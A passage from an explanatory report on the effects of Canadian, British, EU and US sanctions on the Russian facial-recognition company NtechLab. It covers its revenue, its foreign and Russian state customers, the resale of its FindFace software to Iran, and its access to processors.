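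That regulation listed 45 people and no companies. One of them was Natalia Sergunina, the deputy mayor whom the EU had listed in 2023. Another was Maxim Liksutov, the deputy mayor in charge of transport. Canada did not give individual reasons for them either, and it could have listed both simply as senior officials. In 2026 it added NtechLab but not Tevian or VisionLabs. (VizorLabs, which it did add, is a different company from VisionLabs.)

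Canada's measure is much closer to the EU's than to the American one. Nobody in Canada, and no Canadian abroad, may deal in NtechLab's property, do business with the company, or provide it with goods or services unless they have a permit or the regulations make an exception. A Canadian shop therefore can't buy FindFace from the company. Knowingly breaking the rules is punishable by up to five years in prison.

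Canada too had restricted exports to all of Russia long before it listed NtechLab. In March 2022 it banned exports of a broad range of electronics, computers and telecommunications technology, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Canadian sanctions related to Russia*. The ban exempts consumer devices that are generally available to the public and that users can install themselves. The regulations define these devices to include "graphics accelerators", so a shop-bought graphics card could qualify. NtechLab can no longer benefit from this exception, because the listing forbids Canadians to supply it with any goods. The practical effect is probably small, since the government believed that most of those it listed in February 2026 had limited links with Canada.

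### No known British listing

Base's profile of 26 April 2026 shows no British listing of NtechLab. The United Kingdom has since added more than 200 names to its Russia sanctions, judging by the update log of the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *The UK Sanctions List* (2020), last updated on 12 November 2026. The log does not name the additions, so it does not rule out a later listing. The largest addition, in May 2026, covered 85 people and organisations. The UK government's *UK targets hostile and heinous Russian activity with latest sanctions* connects them with the forced deportation of Ukrainian children and with information warfare, not with surveillance in Moscow.

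Britain has sanctioned one of the Moscow system's four software suppliers, Synesis, but over Belarus.

The United Kingdom has not listed NtechLab, so no British asset freeze applies to it. British companies may not send it the many kinds of electronics that the United Kingdom has banned for export to Russia since 2022. But a British shop could pay NtechLab for FindFace if the money did not pass through a sanctioned Russian bank and nobody bound by EU law handled the payment.

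## Effects on NtechLab's sales, suppliers and partners

NtechLab's sales grew after the listings. Revenue reached a record 1.7 billion roubles in 2024, the first full year of the EU asset freeze, and 2 billion in 2025, the first full year under both EU and US sanctions. The share of revenue from customers outside Russia also grew. These figures come from Rostec, the state defence group that owns part of the company, and they do not show what NtechLab would have earned without sanctions. Some of the company's best-known setbacks, including the loss of its founders, came before July 2023, so the listings cannot have caused them.

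### Owners, founders and customers before the listings

Rostec bought part of NtechLab in 2018, according to The Insider's *Founders of facial recognition software developer NtechLab resign*. By 2021 the Russian Direct Investment Fund, a state fund, had also invested in the company, according to IPVM's *Russian Face Rec Suppliers Offer Ethnicity Analytics, Raising Alarm*. Both apparently remained investors, since UNN's *Russia handed over NtechLab facial recognition software to Iran* reported in March 2026 that they held a significant share of the company, though it gave no percentages.

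The founders, Artem Kukharenko and Alexander Kabakov, resigned because NtechLab would not leave Russia. After the poisoning of Navalny in August 2020, they had begun to discuss winding down its Russian projects. One left the country in December 2021 and the other in March 2022. They said they had wanted to move all the staff abroad, but most shareholders sided with the management. NtechLab answered that its board had decided unanimously to stay and that neither founder had used his veto. According to the founders, nobody put the question to a vote.

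Whichever account is right, the dispute was about Russia, not sanctions on NtechLab. Reuters reported the resignations in March 2023, about four months before the EU listing. The company lost Kukharenko, its head of research, and the resignations did not fully restore the founders' standing with the opposition. Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation had put both men on its list of "corrupt figures and warmongers" in 2022, then removed them because they had left Russia and condemned the invasion. It put them back that October because it thought their repentance had not been public enough.

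NtechLab was already looking for growth outside the West before the EU listed it. In August 2022, half a year after the invasion of Ukraine and almost a year before the listing, it had a presence in 23 countries in Europe, North Africa, the Middle East and southern Asia, according to Biometric Update's *NtechLab considering Asia HQ in Thailand*. Its commercial director, Liana Meliksetyan, said that sales in Southeast Asia were growing by more than 40% a year and that the company was considering Thailand for an Asian headquarters. It also hoped to recruit Thai engineers and scientists.

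Business Insider reported in the summer of 2022 that NtechLab had more than 1,100 clients in over 60 countries, including major Western companies and government agencies. The number of countries is hard to reconcile with the 23 that NtechLab gave at about the same time, unless many of the clients bought through resellers or online in countries where the company had no presence.

### How FindFace reached Iran

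In August 2019 NtechLab authorised an Iranian start-up, Rasad Intelligent Technologies (Rasadco), to act as a "systems integration partner" for FindFace. Minin, then chief executive, signed the contract, which became public through data leaked from Russian and Iranian companies. *Eyes of Iran* (Abdelilah and Métézeau, 2026) describes the leak. It is the lead article of an investigation by the journalism group Forbidden Stories with Le Monde, Der Spiegel and other media.

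Another Iranian company, Kama, took over Rasadco's business in 2021 but was apparently selling the software before that. On 3 November 2020 Kama licensed FindFace to BPO, a large Iranian supplier of electronics, for 4 billion rials (about €80,000 at the time). This version worked on recordings. An operator could upload pictures or video, and the software could search 100 million faces in under three seconds. A second contract, from August 2021, covered live recognition on 200 cameras for almost 9 billion rials (about €180,000). Neither licence had an end date. The city of Mashhad and Sharif University of Technology in Tehran also bought the software.

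The 2021 contract bears the stamps of two buyers, BPO and Samaneh Gostar Amin, but only one signature for both. Samaneh Gostar Amin had held shares in a subsidiary of a firm that provided IT services to the Revolutionary Guards and to the ministries of defence and intelligence. That link alone is weak evidence of who used the software. More direct evidence comes from an internal Kama document which, according to Abdelilah and Métézeau, confirms that two security agencies, apparently the Guards and the Intelligence Ministry, used FindFace. They also report that the head of Kama is a member of the Guards.

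Some summaries of the investigation, such as Ruban's (2026) *Iran acquired Russian facial recognition software to use during protests*, call Rasadco itself a front company. Abdelilah and Métézeau describe Rasadco as a start-up and BPO as the shell. Biometric Update's *Iran's authorities using NtechLab's live facial recognition to crush dissent* reports that Le Monde's sources said only that BPO might be a front. Whether Rasadco was a front matters for NtechLab's responsibility, because Rasadco is the only Iranian company NtechLab is shown to have dealt with. The contracts do not establish that NtechLab knew who would buy the software from Rasadco or Kama. Neither NtechLab nor any other organisation the journalists named answered their questions.

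Iran's use of FindFace against protesters is also unproven. Nima Fatemi, an Iranian cybersecurity researcher who saw the documents, assumed that the system was running during the mass killings of January 2026 because he thought the authorities needed everything they had. Nobody has been able to check this in Iran. One father told the journalists that security forces came to his 13-year-old daughter's school after a bank's camera had filmed him handing out leaflets, but his account does not identify the software they used, if any.

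NtechLab made the Iranian deal almost four years before the EU froze its assets. The listings do not affect licences already sold, and they would not stop a similar deal now if NtechLab sold its own software to an Iranian company and no person, bank or product subject to EU or US law was involved. The resale prices suggest that Iran was a small market. The two BPO contracts and the one with Mashhad totalled about €325,000, and it is unclear how much of that NtechLab received.

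### Record revenue in 2024 and 2025

NtechLab signed 450 new contracts in 2024, and its revenue had grown 18-fold in seven years, according to www1.ru's *Detecting Brain Tumors and Alzheimer's Disease from CT Scans* (2025), which cites Rostec. Rostec reported that NtechLab's EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) was 543 million roubles in 2025, according to www1.ru's *Russian AI developer NtechLab entered foreign markets and earned billions* (2026). That is 27% of revenue, but neither announcement gives net profit.

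| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1.7 billion roubles | 2 billion roubles |
| Share from abroad | about 25% | 35% |
| Share from Russia | 70% | 65% |
| Sales abroad, calculated from the shares | about 425 million roubles | 700 million roubles |
| Sales in Russia, calculated from the shares | about 1.19 billion roubles | 1.3 billion roubles |

These figures are not fully consistent. The shares for 2024 add up to only 95%. More seriously, Rostec said revenue grew by 30% in 2025, but a rise from 1.7 to 2 billion is about 18%, and rounding cannot explain the difference. If the 30% is right, revenue in 2024 was closer to 1.5 billion. With either 2024 figure, sales abroad probably grew by more than sales in Russia.

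This suggests that the listings did not seriously hurt NtechLab's exports. They may still have done some harm, because a company can lose European customers and still grow by selling more elsewhere. Growth also seems to have slowed. An 18-fold increase over seven years averages about 50% a year, well above the 18% or 30% of 2025. But most young companies slow down as they get bigger, and without revenue figures for 2021, 2022 and 2023, it is impossible to tell whether NtechLab slowed down before or after the EU listing.

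The Russian IT market as a whole provides a rough comparison. TASS's *Russian IT market totaled $29.8 bln in 2024* reported that it grew by 20% that year, according to the Russian technology group T1, which expected somewhat slower growth in 2025. NtechLab's total growth in 2025 was therefore either close to that forecast or comfortably above it, depending on which of Rostec's figures is right. None of these growth rates is adjusted for inflation.

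NtechLab's public statements do little to show how sanctions have affected it. In October 2025 remarks published in Rostec's *NtechLab Plans to Implement AI Solutions in Algeria* (2025), its chief executive, Aleksey Palamarchuk, forecast that international projects would bring in more than 25% of that year's revenue and did not mention sanctions. The reports of the company's 2024 and 2025 results do not mention them either. A company seeking business from foreign governments has an obvious reason not to mention that it is on two sanctions lists, so these omissions are weak evidence that the listings did not matter.

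### Customers abroad

NtechLab's new foreign business is in countries that do not apply the EU or US measures. In 2025 it signed what www1.ru calls strategic agreements in Algeria, South Africa and Thailand. Rostec described the Algerian document as a letter of intent with a state research centre to exchange information, experience and technology, so it was not a sale. NtechLab signed a similar agreement with an Algerian IT company, and the parties discussed installing NtechLab's software in airports. Palamarchuk called Algeria "a new country for us". Most of the 700 million roubles from abroad must therefore have come from older customers or from deals that Rostec did not name.

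The listings may have added to the pressure on NtechLab to turn to these markets, but the Thai plans of 2022 show that the move had started earlier. The war is more likely to have started it, since it made surveillance software from any Russian supplier hard to sell in Europe, and the restrictions on Russian banks made it harder to pay such a supplier.

NtechLab included Europe in its list of markets in 2022. In October 2025 Palamarchuk said that customers in 34 countries used the company's products, and named Latin America, North Africa, the Middle East and the CIS (a group of former Soviet republics), but not Europe. He was giving examples, so the company may still have customers there. Any EU customer that still paid NtechLab would be breaking the law, so neither side would want to publicise the relationship.

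The EU listing probably had its clearest effect on any European sales that remained in July 2023, when EU law began to prohibit payments to NtechLab. How much business remained by then is unknown. Many Western customers may have already left because of the invasion or the bad publicity of 2022. No customer or partner appears to have publicly blamed the listing for a break with NtechLab, and it is unclear what became of the company's ties with the four EU firms that Gregorová named in 2021.

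Published customer counts don't show whether NtechLab's business has shrunk or grown since 2022. Business Insider reported that year that the company had 1,100 clients in over 60 countries. NtechLab now advertises "400 major customers" in 34 countries, according to Abdelilah and Métézeau, but that count leaves out smaller customers. The 34 countries are also more than the 23 where NtechLab said it was present in 2022, and by April 2026 its chairman, Vasily Brovko, was speaking of 37.

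### The Russian state as a customer

Russian government bodies provided 40% of NtechLab's revenue in 2025, or about 800 million roubles, and Russian businesses another 25%. Brovko said that 77 of Russia's regions used the company's products. Many of the public contracts are part of "Safe City", a programme under which regional authorities connect street cameras to a common centre. In the Penza region, NtechLab and a partner connected 1,600 cameras, according to Rostec (2026). In Yamal, in the Arctic, about 5,000 cameras use FindFace, www1.ru reported in March 2025.

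At a meeting with Putin in 2026, Rostec's Chemezov promoted NtechLab's technology, saying it had helped find more than 120 missing children and nearly 3,000 criminals in the Novosibirsk region in 2025, according to www1.ru's *FindFace Multi by NtechLab* (2026). Rostec owns part of NtechLab, so Chemezov had an interest in promoting it, and his totals do not show how many of these people the police would have found anyway or how often the software picked out the wrong person.

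This demand does not look like a response to the listings. Moscow had been running FindFace across the city since 2020, and by March 2023 the system had spread to ten other Russian cities. According to Rostec's *Domestic AI Helped Find more than 5,000 Criminals and Missing People* (2026), the Novosibirsk region had used it for three years by March 2026, so it would have started a few months before the EU acted. The exit of Western technology firms probably made little difference to this part of the business, because NtechLab's rivals in the Moscow system were already Russian or Russian-Belarusian. State purchasing gave the company a large income that neither the EU nor the US could block.

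Airports may become another source of domestic sales. In July 2025 major Russian airports were preparing to adopt NtechLab's security software, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Airports to Begin Rollout of AI-Powered Security Systems*, which cited the broadcaster RTVI. The software analyses camera footage to detect people trying to evade security checks, passengers who stray onto the tarmac, and badly parked service vehicles. NtechLab said that it had successfully tested the system at one of Moscow's four airports, but it did not name that airport or any others that would get the system, or give a timetable. The report came a week after Ukrainian drone attacks had disrupted flights across the country. The attacks might have made airports more willing to spend on security, though most of the functions NtechLab described have little to do with drones. The plans show that NtechLab could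 still attract interest from large Russian customers while under sanctions, but they are not yet evidence of revenue.

NtechLab has also expanded beyond facial recognition. Doctors in Moscow clinics use its software to detect strokes on CT scans, and it has developed similar tools for brain tumours and early signs of Alzheimer's disease. City authorities use its video analysis to check that rubbish has been collected and to catch scooter riders who break the rules. Sanctions could have encouraged this expansion, but the company could also have just wanted to sell more to cities that already had the cameras.

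### Processors after the listings

It is not publicly known which processors NtechLab has used since the listings, or whether it has replaced American ones with Chinese models, older stock or rented computing time. The available evidence covers Russia as a whole, which imported more than $502 million of Western-made chips in the first half of 2023, according to classified customs data that the Russian outlet Verstka obtained, as reported in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Verstka* (2023). The imports included over $98 million from Analog Devices and over $75 million from Xilinx.

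These figures show that the Russia-wide export controls failed to keep out many of the goods they covered, but they are little evidence of how NtechLab was affected. The figures end just before the EU listing and almost eighteen months before the American one. Analog Devices and Xilinx are also not known for graphics processors, the type of chip NtechLab had used.

NtechLab has released new products since 2023, which suggests that it has found enough computing power to keep developing software. A shortage serious enough to stop its research would probably have shown by now, but higher hardware prices would be harder to detect. NtechLab mainly sells software, and a city or shop that buys its own servers bears the extra cost of getting processors into Russia. The company's EBITDA would also reveal little about spending on its own machines, because it excludes depreciation, where most of the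 cost of a purchased server appears. Even if the accounts showed a rise in hardware costs, most of it would probably be due to the controls that have applied to every Russian buyer since 2022, rather than to NtechLab's place on the Entity List.
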